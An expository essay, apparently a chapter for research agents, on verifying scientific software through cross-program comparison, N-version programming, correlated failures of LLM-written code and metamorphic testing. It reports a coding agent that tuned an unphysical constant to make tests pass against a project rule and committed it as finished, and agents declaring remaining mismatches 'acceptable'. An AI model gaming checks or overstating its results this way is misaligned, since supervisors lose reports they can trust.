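Materials scientists have made a similar comparison with a much better result. Density functional theory (DFT) is a method for calculating the properties of molecules and solids from the density of their electrons. More than 15,000 papers a year use it. The theory contains one term that nobody knows exactly, so scientists choose an approximation to it, called a functional. Once they choose one, the equations are complete, and every program that solves them should give the same answer.

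For years, density functional theory programs did not agree with one another. Even for silicon, one of the best-studied materials, published predictions of the distance between atoms differed from one another by about as much as they differed from experiment. In 2016, *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues) reported a joint test by 69 developers and expert users. They ran 15 programs in 40 variants on crystals of 71 chemical elements, a total of 18,602 calculations, all with the same functional.

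Each variant calculated how a crystal's energy E changes as its volume V grows or shrinks. To compare variants *a* and *b* on element *i*, the group lined up the lowest points of the two energy curves and calculated

Δᵢ(a, b) = √( ∫ [E_b,i(V) − E_a,i(V)]² dV / (0.12 V₀,i) ),

where V₀,i is the average of the two equilibrium volumes and the integral runs from 0.94 V₀,i to 1.06 V₀,i. Dividing by the width of that range, 0.12 V₀,i, makes Δᵢ a typical gap between the curves, in units of energy. The overall Δ for a pair of variants is the average over all 71 elements.

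The measure has two advantages over comparing a single property. If Δᵢ is small, every property that follows from the energy curve, such as the crystal's size or its resistance to compression, must agree closely. Because Δ compares variants in pairs, nobody has to decide beforehand which program is right.

Most of the recent variants agreed about as well as high-precision experiments agree with one another. A summary on the Matter Modeling Stack Exchange, a forum for specialists, puts the difference at less than 1 millielectronvolt (meV) per atom, compared with about 25 meV for the typical energy of heat motion at room temperature. Lejaeghere and colleagues write that such agreement had not existed five to ten years earlier, and some older variants still fell short of it. They traced the remaining differences to numerical details and to how the programs handle the effects of relativity on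 electrons in heavy atoms.

This agreement concerns what the group calls precision, which is how closely the programs solve the same equations. Accuracy, or closeness to the real crystal, also depends on the functional. If the functional makes silicon slightly too large, 40 variants will all make it too large by the same amount. A research agent that runs two DFT programs with the same functional can detect a fault in one of them, but it cannot tell from the comparison whether the functional suits the material.

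### A coding agent and its reference implementation

An agent can also use differential testing while it is still writing a program, with a reference implementation as the standard. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026), a physicist, describes supervising the coding agent Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it built CLAX-PT, a module of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The reference was CLASS-PT, an established C program. The agent had CLASS-PT's output before it wrote each function, and the aim was to match that output to within about 1 percent.

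Nguyen documented 15 issues and reports that the agent resolved ten of them alone. In each case a test showed a clear numerical difference, and the agent compared intermediate quantities with those from CLASS-PT until it found the step responsible. One problem was a matrix that one program stored by rows and the other by columns. Another was a grid with evenly spaced points where CLASS-PT used logarithmic spacing. Nguyen helped resolve two more issues faster by noticing that a result had the wrong size.

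Nine would be a fairer count of the repairs than ten, because Nguyen's appendix classifies one of the ten as the agent introducing a patch that Nguyen soon rejected.

The remaining issues were much harder to fix. The module produces nine power spectra, curves that show how strong clustering is at each length scale. The three that exclude the effects of galaxy motions soon matched the reference to within 1 percent, but the six that include them were wrong by 8 to 86 percent. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one spectrum and made another worse.

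The cause was a mistaken assumption by the agent. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the clustering of galaxies, and large-scale motions have since blurred it. The agent's design treated this blurring as equal in all directions, but it is stronger along the line of sight. CLASS-PT has two branches of code, one for each treatment, and the agent had read both and chosen the simpler one. When Nguyen asked it in general terms to reconsider the design, it defended its choice. It switched only after Nguyen named the missing physics, then rebuilt the calculation in one session. Errors fell to 1–2 percent or below.

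Two spectra still missed the target. The relevant formula was

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple(k),

where k is a wavenumber (large k means small distances) and Σ measures the blurring. The agent put an adjustable number α in front of the second Σ²k², tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1 percent. It committed this version as finished. The project had a written rule against "fudge factors", but the agent regarded α as a free parameter of an existing formula.

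The number 0.27 has no physical meaning. It does not appear in CLASS-PT, and no derivation produces it. It compensated for this part of the code still treating the blurring as equal in all directions. Fifty minutes later, a proper three-line fix with no adjustable number replaced the patch.

### Why several parameter points expose such a patch

The patch passed because the agent had tuned it on the same case that the tests used, which was one set of cosmological parameters at one moment in cosmic history. The tests compared hundreds of values of k, but all came from that case.

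In the correct formula, the blurring depends on the growth rate *f*, which measures how fast matter is clumping together. Because *f* changes with the cosmological parameters, a fixed correction cannot work for all their values. As a simplified example, suppose a program leaves out an effect equal to *f*². At *f* = 0.7 the missing amount is 0.49, so adding a constant of 0.49 corrects the output. At *f* = 0.8 the missing amount is 0.64, so the same constant supplies only about three quarters of it, and a test there would fail. A correct formula passes at both points without adjustment.

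The test points must be far enough apart for the error to exceed the tolerance, and the agent must not tune its program on all of them. An agent that sees every point can add a second constant to fit the data when the first one fails, so some points should stay hidden until the program is finished.

CLAX-PT does not show how well this works in practice. Nguyen recommends testing at varied parameters and writes that the project did so from the beginning, but also that these tests did not catch the patch. According to one part of the account, a simpler probe did. Setting α to 0 pushed errors above 1 percent even in spectra that ignore galaxy motions, which suggested that α was making up for a defect elsewhere. According to another part, the patch was caught when Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory. The agent correctly answered that it stood for nothing, but had not raised the question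 itself.

Nguyen concludes that supervision, more than the model's ability, determined whether the code was trustworthy, but one project with one supervisor is not enough to separate the effects of supervision and model ability. The project does show that after an agent has adjusted a program until it matches the reference, the match is no longer independent evidence that the program is right.

### Which side is wrong?

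Nguyen's agent could assume that CLASS-PT was right. In other cases the reference may be wrong, as it was for most of the bugs that McKeeman's team found. Tables of measurements can also serve as references, and they contain mistakes too.

*Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) gives two examples from chemistry. The researchers trained neural networks on a database of about 17,000 molecules to predict how well each dissolves in water, then examined the molecules with the largest prediction errors. For one molecule, the database held the solubility of a breakdown product instead. For another, the literature contained two values of log S, the logarithm of the solubility. The database had −1.44, but the network's prediction was closer to the other value, −4.54. The two measured solubilities differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

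An automatic score would have counted both examples as failures of the network. The researchers suggest using large prediction errors to find suspect entries, since nobody could check 17,000 measurements by hand. But a prediction alone cannot show that an entry is wrong. In the first example, someone had to identify which substance the original measurement described. In the second, the network's agreement with −4.54 is only a reason to recheck both measurements.

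A third program can help locate the fault. In one of Centaur's tests, TensorFlow gave different results on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. The fault could have been in TensorFlow itself or in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library that it uses on graphics processors. PyTorch also uses cuDNN, but its results agreed on both processors, so the researchers concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow. Trusting the result that most programs give is less reliable, because those programs may share a copied mistake.

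If no third program is available, an agent can look for a simpler input on which the two programs still disagree and work out the answer by hand, or it can read the code of both programs at the first step where their results differ. Without such evidence, it should report that the results conflict and not say which is correct.

### How eight software projects checked for agreement

Agents increasingly rewrite scientific software, and each rewrite needs to be compared with the original. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues from OpenAI and academic and industry partners, covers eight such projects from 2026. The projects used very different standards for how closely a rewrite had to match the original.

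| Project | Task | Main standard of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM | Speed up a simulator of DNA sequencing | Identical output, byte for byte |
| cyvcf2 | Modernise the packaging of a genetics library | Existing tests still pass |
| MHCflurry | Move an immunology model from TensorFlow to PyTorch | Predictions for 315 cases match within a very small tolerance |
| hifiasm | Speed up a program that assembles genomes | Same score for the order of the DNA fragments |
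| rustar-aligner | Rewrite STAR, which finds where RNA fragments belong in a genome | Five properties of each fragment match, for 10,000 fragments from yeast |
| RustQC | Combine 15 quality-control tools into one | Same numbers from the complete workflow |
| bayesm | Rewrite a statistics package | Estimated averages within 0.25 standard deviations |
| HelixForge | Insert known mutations into real DNA data faster | Mutations appear at the requested frequency, in a matched comparison with an older tool |

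The STAR rewrite gives the best account of locating faults by comparing intermediate values. The agents got stuck at about 90 percent agreement because several faults overlapped. Repairing one made the test results worse, so the agents undid the repair. The team then let the agents add diagnostic messages to both the original STAR and the rewrite, and follow single fragments through each. This showed where the two programs diverged, so the agents could remove the faults one at a time, even when a correct repair temporarily lowered the score. One recurring fault was `>=` (greater than or equal to) where STAR has `>`, which changes the result only when two values are equal. Agreement eventually exceeded 99.8 percent.

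That figure covers only the five properties the team compared. More faults appeared when the team ran the rewrite as part of a complete workflow. The rewrite had added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality, and had dropped information that a later program needed to estimate gene activity.

The bayesm project had a similar experience when the team added a new method for drawing random samples from a statistical model. Its averages agreed with those of the older method, well within the tolerance. But the comparison did not cover a parameter that describes how quantities vary together, and the new method was biased for that parameter. The team found the bias by testing the method on simulated data with known parameters. For another addition to the package, predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original program, but the averages for 11 of 14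 coefficients were outside the tolerance.

The comparison can also be faulty. A check in HelixForge reported a data imbalance caused only by how the check selected its sample. The agents responded by changing the program, which was not at fault.

Agents were also not good at judging whether their own program's output matched the reference. In the RustQC project, the agent nearly always identified the remaining small differences but tended to declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". Philip Ewels, who led the project, therefore used ordinary test code with a fixed reference to decide whether the outputs matched. Testing on real data was also important, because many unusual cases appeared only in large sequencing files.

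Li and colleagues did not rerun most of the tests. The contributors selected and described their own projects, and several work for OpenAI, which sells coding agents. The report is therefore good evidence of how people check such rewrites, but it cannot show how many faults they missed.

### Programs that share code

A faithful rewrite is a poor check on the original. If STAR places some fragments wrongly, a program built to imitate it should place them wrongly too, and the 99.8 percent agreement would include those mistakes. The problem is greater where the two programs run the same code. RustQC's agents reused some of the C libraries behind the original tools to keep the output identical, so comparing RustQC with those tools cannot reveal a fault in the shared libraries.

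Shared code is easy to overlook. PyTorch and TensorFlow come from different companies, but both pass some operations to cuDNN, where a fault could give the same wrong result in both. An agent unaware of this might take their agreement as strong evidence. Scientific programs with different names may also contain the same routine, copied from one research group to another, without any mention in their documentation.

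Before relying on agreement between two programs, an agent should list the libraries that each uses for the calculation and search the source code for passages that look copied. If the overlap is large, the agent needs a program that differs in the shared part. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compared separate implementations of the same training procedure. Comparing the first pair could not expose some faults, but versions that differed in something the pair shared did expose them. Even programs that share no code can contain the same mistake, because two programmers can make it independently.

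## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Two research groups that had written their simulation codes separately disagreed about supercooled water for seven years, until one of the codes turned out to be faulty. A second implementation can therefore expose an error that the original programmers would not have found alone. But experiments since the 1980s show that programmers working separately make the same mistakes surprisingly often.

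### The dispute over supercooled water

Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but below about −40 °C it freezes almost instantly, so physicists have studied colder liquid water largely through simulations. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes how two such simulations gave conflicting results. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton had found that deeply supercooled water could take two liquid forms, one denser than the other. In 2011, David Chandler of Berkeley announced that he and his student David Limmer had found only one.

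Both groups had calculated how the water's free energy depends on its density. Each phase appears as a minimum in the free energy, and Princeton found two liquid minima where Berkeley found one. Both groups had used the same model of the forces between molecules, ST2, so their results should have been identical.

At first the two groups exchanged molecular configurations to confirm that they were simulating the same model. Relations soured in 2012. The Berkeley group argued that Princeton had not run its simulations long enough, and that its second liquid was really ice that had not finished forming. This was a reasonable idea, but it took years to test because the calculations were slow. The Princeton group made its code three or four times faster, repeated the work with half a dozen methods and still found two liquids.

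At a conference in 2013, Jeremy Palmer of the Princeton group suggested that the Berkeley code had a bug. The group needed the code to check this, but its requests went unanswered for more than two years. Limmer told *Physics Today* that he had been willing to share it but had no time or staff to prepare it for outsiders. Early in 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were freely available on request. The Princeton group asked again, appealed to the journal's editors and received a working version. Palmer took about a week to pick out three or four places where a bug might be, and the team found the fault within months.

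The fault was in a method called hybrid Monte Carlo. The program gives the molecules random starting velocities, lets them move for a short time, and then accepts the new arrangement with probability

min[1, exp(−(ΔK + ΔU)/kT)],

where ΔK and ΔU are the changes in kinetic and potential energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This rule is correct only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that molecules have at temperature T. The Berkeley code instead swapped the velocities of atoms between pairs of molecules, in a way that did not allow for ST2's molecules being rigid. According to Palmer, Poole and colleagues, in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, when the target was 300 kelvin, the starting velocities corresponded to about 597 kelvin for the molecules' movement through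 space and 3 kelvin for their rotation.

Those two figures average 300. A rigid water molecule can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so its total kinetic energy would have looked right. Someone had to examine the two kinds of motion separately to see the problem.

The Princeton group ran the Berkeley code unchanged and got Berkeley's published result. When the group corrected only the velocities, the same code produced two liquids. Limmer still defended the work, arguing that nothing in principle requires a particular way of choosing velocities. Palmer and colleagues agree that other distributions are possible, but say that each needs its own acceptance rule, and that the Berkeley code used the standard one. The outcome settles how the ST2 model behaves, but experiments must determine whether real water has two liquid forms.

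The missing code caused most of the delay, and the published description could not replace it. Limmer and Chandler's *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2013) mentions "Boltzmann distributed velocities", which is the correct method. Anyone who wrote a new program from that description would have found two liquids and known that the results conflicted, but not why. An independent reimplementation can reveal that a fault exists, but finding it usually requires reading or running the original code.

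### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers have long hoped to use separately written programs to prevent failures as well as find them. In *N-version programming*, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. A controller runs all the versions on each input and adopts the answer most of them give.

If the versions fail independently, the benefit is large. Suppose that each of three programs fails on 5 percent of inputs. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together, and the probability of this is

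3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or 0.725 percent. Now suppose that each program still fails on 5 percent of inputs, but that one fault common to all three accounts for 1 percent. On the remaining 99 percent of inputs, each program fails independently with probability *q* = 0.04/0.99, or about 4.04 percent. The vote then fails with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × (3*q*² − 2*q*³) ≈ 0.0147,

or 1.47 percent, which is twice as often. Two more programs would cut the first figure to about 0.12 percent. They could not bring the second below 1 percent if they had the common fault too.

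John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that independently written programs fail independently, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. They published a test of the assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decided from radar points whether a simplified missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to check 15 mostly geometric conditions and combine the results. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

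Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 yes-or-no results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

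About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but handled only one of the two angles that indicate a line, 0 and 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom cannot explain them.

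Critics objected that the programmers were students, but the most experienced of them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and wrote that N-version programming may still help, though less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

### Why separate work does not guarantee separate failures

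Programs can fail on the same inputs just because some inputs are harder than others, even if their programmers never communicate or make the same mistake. Suppose that 10 percent of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on any given hard input, and that no program fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 5 percent of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.10 × 0.5², or 2.5 percent, which is ten times as many.

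Let θ be the share of all possible programs that fail on a given input. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ² over the inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Programs therefore fail together more often when difficulty is spread more unevenly over the inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an analysis of this kind in 1985.

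The structure of a program can have a similar effect. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives the example of an output that is true if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition changes the output only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Unrelated mistakes in two programs will therefore tend to show on the same inputs. If the correct output is false on a tenth of inputs, the programs will fail together about ten times as often as independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's problem contains many such conditions, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case. Some of the excess they measured could therefore come from their choice of problem.

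For very reliable programs, nobody can verify independence by testing. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in a trillion runs, and confirming that rate would take many trillions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that neither experiments nor arguments adequately support the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

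### The same experiment with coding agents

An agent can write 27 programs in an afternoon, without the expense of hiring 27 programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each model wrote the launch program in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no program.

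On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much larger share than in 1986. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others shared the remaining ten. The 18 include programs in all three languages and from more than one coding tool.

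The 419 inputs all involve a condition about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. When the triangle has a wide angle, the circumcircle is much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program that uses it will wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

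A second cause was that the specification leaves open whether a program should measure the interior angle between two lines, which is at most 180 degrees, or may use the angle on the other side. Both readings give the same answer in exact arithmetic. But the experiment requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, which can make the two readings give different answers close to the threshold. Here "wrong" means only that a program chose a different reading from the reference program.

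Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is fair for the angle problem but less so for the circle problem, because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle is clear, though easy to get wrong. The circle problem caused nearly all of the shared failures, so a better-worded specification might not have prevented many of them.

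Voting reduced the mean number of failed inputs from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for majority votes over all 17,296 possible groups of three. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the mean for single programs. Other programs easily outvoted it because they shared few of its failures. Voting helped much less with the common fault, which was present in 38 percent of the programs. In 31 percent of the groups, at least two members had the fault, so the group failed on all 419 inputs.

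These results come from one specification and one attempt per combination of model and language. The specification is famous, and the 1986 paper describes some of the faults, so the models' training data may have included discussions of the problem.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models attempt many more problems, 224 from programming contests, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

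To measure independence, they compared the programs in pairs. If program *i* fails F_i of T tests and program *j* fails F_j, then the number of tests that both should fail by chance is

E = F_i × F_j / T.

For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and the other fails 5, they should share 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 failure on average by chance. If they share 4, chance alone probably doesn't explain it. To judge how surprising an overlap is, the team divided the excess over the expected number by its standard deviation. Here the excess is 3 failures and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the overlap is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average.

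Across all pairs, the average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The formula treats every test as equally hard, so part of the excess arises because some tests are harder than others, not because programs make identical mistakes. The cause matters little to someone relying on a vote, because the vote fails either way.

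A single program passed every test for its problem 88 percent of the time, and majority votes of three did so 90 percent of the time. This improvement was 0.43 of what independent failures would have allowed. Votes of five did hardly better, at 0.44. The result depended on what the three programs had in common:

| Feature | Share of the possible gain if all three have it in common | Share if they differ |
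|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The best pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97 percent, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98 percent. Combining a strong model with weaker ones that can outvote it helps little.

The team also read about 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. In another problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time on large inputs, and the strongest models never made this mistake. The study included no frontier models. Newer models would probably fail less often, but the study doesn't show whether their remaining failures would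 overlap less.

### Voting and detection

An agent checking its tools only needs to learn that something is wrong, whereas a vote among programs has to produce the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. A research agent can likewise stop and investigate when its programs disagree.

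Detecting a fault is easier than getting the right answer by majority vote. If two of three programs share a fault and the third is sound, the vote gives the wrong answer, but the sound program's output still differs from the others and reveals the problem. A comparison of two programs misses a fault only if both give the same wrong output.

How often two wrong programs agree depends on the type of output. If the answer is yes or no, they must agree whenever both are wrong. If each program fails independently on 5 percent of inputs, a pair will therefore give matching wrong answers on 0.25 percent. If the answer is a number with many digits, unrelated mistakes will almost never produce the same value within a narrow tolerance, so comparing the outputs would catch nearly all of these double failures. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister,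 Sun and Vouk, 1987) presents a reliability model built around this distinction between agreement and correctness. An agent should therefore compare the numbers behind a decision as well as the decision itself, because two programs may both find an effect significant when one estimates it at 0.3 and the other at 0.7.

A fault shared by two programs is more dangerous, because it can give the same wrong number in both, though it does not always. In the 1986 experiment, the mistake about points on a straight line caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed. The second program failed only on inputs where the first also failed, so comparing the two would still have exposed the fault on the other 194 inputs.

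The experiment with coding agents allows a similar estimate. Suppose an agent has one of the 18 programs with the circle fault and compares it with another of the 48, chosen at random. Of the 47 candidates, 30 do not have the fault, so the agent has a 64 percent chance of choosing one that can expose it. Even with such a program, 200 random tests would reveal the fault only 8 percent of the time, because it appears on about one random input in 2,400. The agent would need roughly 7,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it, but far fewer if it deliberately tried awkward cases, such as three points that are nearly in line.

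*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) directly measured how often comparing programs reveals errors. Each of 16 models wrote ten programs for each of many short tasks, and the researchers looked for any input on which a model's programs gave different outputs. Such differences revealed 69 percent of the tasks with errors in one collection and 66 percent in another. Using fifty programs per task instead of ten raised the rate by only 8 percentage points. For most of the remaining tasks, the model seems to make the same mistake nearly every time.

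There were no false alarms, because when a task has one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. Comparing scientific programs would produce some false alarms, because their results can differ through rounding or legitimate choices of method.

### What an agent can vary

An agent that writes a second program can choose the model, the language, the algorithm and the source of the specification.

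Of the choices Nogueira and colleagues tested, changing the model made the largest difference. The benefit varied a lot between pairs of models, and pairs of weak models shared the most failures. But different models often make the same mistake. In the repeated launch experiment, among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same coding tool and 55 percent of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs. For detecting faults, the second model can be weaker than the first, as long as it fails on different inputs. A weak model will take up the agent's time, though, because many of the disagreements will come from errors in the second program.

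Writing the second program in a different language helps less. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 55 percent failed on exactly the same inputs. Bishop similarly concluded from experiments with human programmers that the choice of language had little effect on common faults in the specification or design. A wrong formula gives the same wrong answer in any language. A different language does change the compiler and usually the libraries, so it protects better against faults in those.

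Asking for variety does not reliably produce it. One of Nogueira and colleagues' prompts asked for unconventional solutions but had almost no effect. *More Programs or More Rolls?* (2026) compared programs that use a language model to write database queries. The code of any two looked different, yet 21 of 66 pairs of generated programs succeeded and failed on exactly the same items. Across a slightly larger set of pairs, code similarity did not correlate with how often the results differed. Half of the generated programs were presented as looking up information or checking their own work but did neither. Some others had code to repair a bad query, but it never ran because the first query raised no error.

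Changing the algorithm is more promising. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) have a model solve both the original problem and a transformed version, and check that the two solutions are consistent. One transformation reverses the problem, so that the second program works back from the output to the input. In one of their examples, GPT-4o solved a text puzzle only 7 percent of the time, and its most common wrong program appeared 23 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer would have selected the wrong program, but the reversed problem exposed it. Over two collections of problems, the method raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16 percent compared with alternatives such as generated tests.

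Reversal can miss errors in scientific code. If a model misunderstands a sign convention, it may use the wrong sign in both directions, and the mistakes will cancel, as they did in Google's defective processor core, which could decrypt messages it had encrypted incorrectly. An agent can also solve the original problem by a cruder method. For the circle condition, it could try many possible centres and record the smallest radius that covers all three points. This is slow but doesn't require a circumcircle formula.

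Programs written by different models, in different languages and with different algorithms still share a specification. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When the project compared the finished programs, all seven faults it found came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Five of them affected only one program each, because the teams had read the text differently, and comparison is good at exposing such faults. The other two each affected two programs.

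If the specification is wrong, programs that follow it will agree. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined agents that write programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification. While writing programs and proofs, the three agents noticed mistakes in 39 to 44 of 81 faulty specifications. In another 24 to 34 cases, they proved that their programs met the faulty specification. Comparing each faulty specification with a separately written one worked better. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty one in 76 cases and Kimi in 62. Bishop is more cautious about routinely using several specifications, because they may accidentally differ in meaning and each difference takes effort to resolve.

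In science, a second specification often exists already. An agent could write one program from the equations in the original paper and another from a textbook or a later derivation, without looking at the first program. The agent that built CLAX-PT, by contrast, had read the code of its reference program and checked each function against it. Using two sources helps only if they are independent. If the textbook took its formula from the paper, both programs will contain any mistake in that formula, and comparing them won't reveal it.

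## How can an agent check a result when it has nothing to compare it with?

Often there is no second program to compare a tool with, and writing one would take too long. An agent can still test the tool if it knows how the output should change when the input changes. It can also give the tool data with a known answer, or compare the tool's behaviour with records of successful runs.

### Rules for how an output must change

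To use a metamorphic relation, an agent runs a tool on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the tool again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* gives an example from genetics, using programs that count how many RNA fragments, called reads, come from each gene. If a tester duplicates all the reads from one gene and runs the program again, that gene's count should double and the other counts should stay the same, whatever the correct counts are.

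The choice of relation matters, as a small example shows. The variance of *n* values with mean x̄ measures how widely they are spread. For a sample it is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1).

Suppose a routine for sample variance divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1. This is an easy mistake to make, because NumPy's variance function divides by *n* by default while the one in pandas divides by *n* − 1. For the data 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the squared distances from the mean add up to 10, so the correct variance is 10/4 = 2.5. The faulty routine returns 10/5 = 2.0, which looks plausible too.

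One well-known relation is that multiplying every value by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*². The faulty routine passes this test because scaling changes the sum in the numerator, and the fault is in the denominator. It also passes if the agent shuffles the values or adds the same number to each. To expose the fault, the agent has to change *n*, for example by including every value twice, which doubles the sum of squares to 20 and *n* to 10.

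| Data | Correct routine | Faulty routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Every value multiplied by 10 | 250 | 200 |
| Every value included twice | 2.22 | 2.0 |

Duplicating the data should multiply the variance by 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 8/9 for five values. The faulty routine's output does not change, so the agent can detect the fault without knowing that the right answer was 2.5. The agent should use a small data set, because with 1,000 values the expected ratio is 0.9995, and a tolerance of 0.1 percent would hide the fault.

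The relation can also be wrong. An agent might reason that duplicating the data doesn't change how spread out they are, so the variance should stay the same. The faulty routine would pass that test and the correct one would fail. An agent should therefore derive each relation from the definition of the quantity, not from intuition about how it should behave.

An agent can also use relations between results to detect incomplete data. If its search of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank stops at 1,000 entries, it can repeat the search for each year separately and add up the counts. If the total is higher than 1,000, the first search was incomplete.

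### How well the relations work on scientific software

Metamorphic testing has a good record in science, although few studies measure how much it misses. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) applied it to several programs whose outputs are hard to verify. *Testing Scientific Software* reports that the method found faults in partial differential equation solvers that tests on special inputs with known answers could not find. Testers have used a statistical version for programs with random outputs, such as a health care simulation.

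Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, planted different types of fault in 12 small programs, such as faults that broke a conservation law or changed the shape of a trajectory. A set of metamorphic relations scored 1 if it detected every planted fault that made a real difference, and 0 if it detected none. Relations designed for the type of fault being tested scored 0.275 on average, and other relations scored 0.061. So it helps to know what kind of fault to look for, but even well-matched relations missed most of the faults. The advantage was also smaller than the large effect the team had set as its target beforehand.

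The study also describes false alarms. A correct simulation may obey an exact law of physics only approximately, because it advances in small steps. A check on energy conservation therefore needs a tolerance, just as a comparison between two programs does.

Good metamorphic relations take time and expertise to find. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) describes this work as costly, and adds that a broken relation does not show which function contains the fault. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to test 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation to find properties the code was supposed to have, including invariants and metamorphic relations. It then wrote tests with Hypothesis, a library that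 generates many inputs and searches for one that breaks the property. Before reporting a bug, the agent had to consider whether its own test was at fault.

Samples from the Wald distribution, which describes quantities such as waiting times, should never be negative. The agent tested this in NumPy and found some that were. The code subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which left little except rounding error. NumPy's developers accepted a fix. The test exposed the fault only because some samples fell below zero. It would have missed the same error if a sample had changed from 0.002 to 0.001.

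The agent filed 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged that 56 percent described real bugs and 32 percent were worth sending to the developers. Each report cost $5.56 on average, or $9.93 per real bug by the team's estimate. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the team drew the 50 reports after excluding the fifth that a model had scored lowest. If none of the excluded reports described real bugs, the cost would be about $12.40 per real bug.

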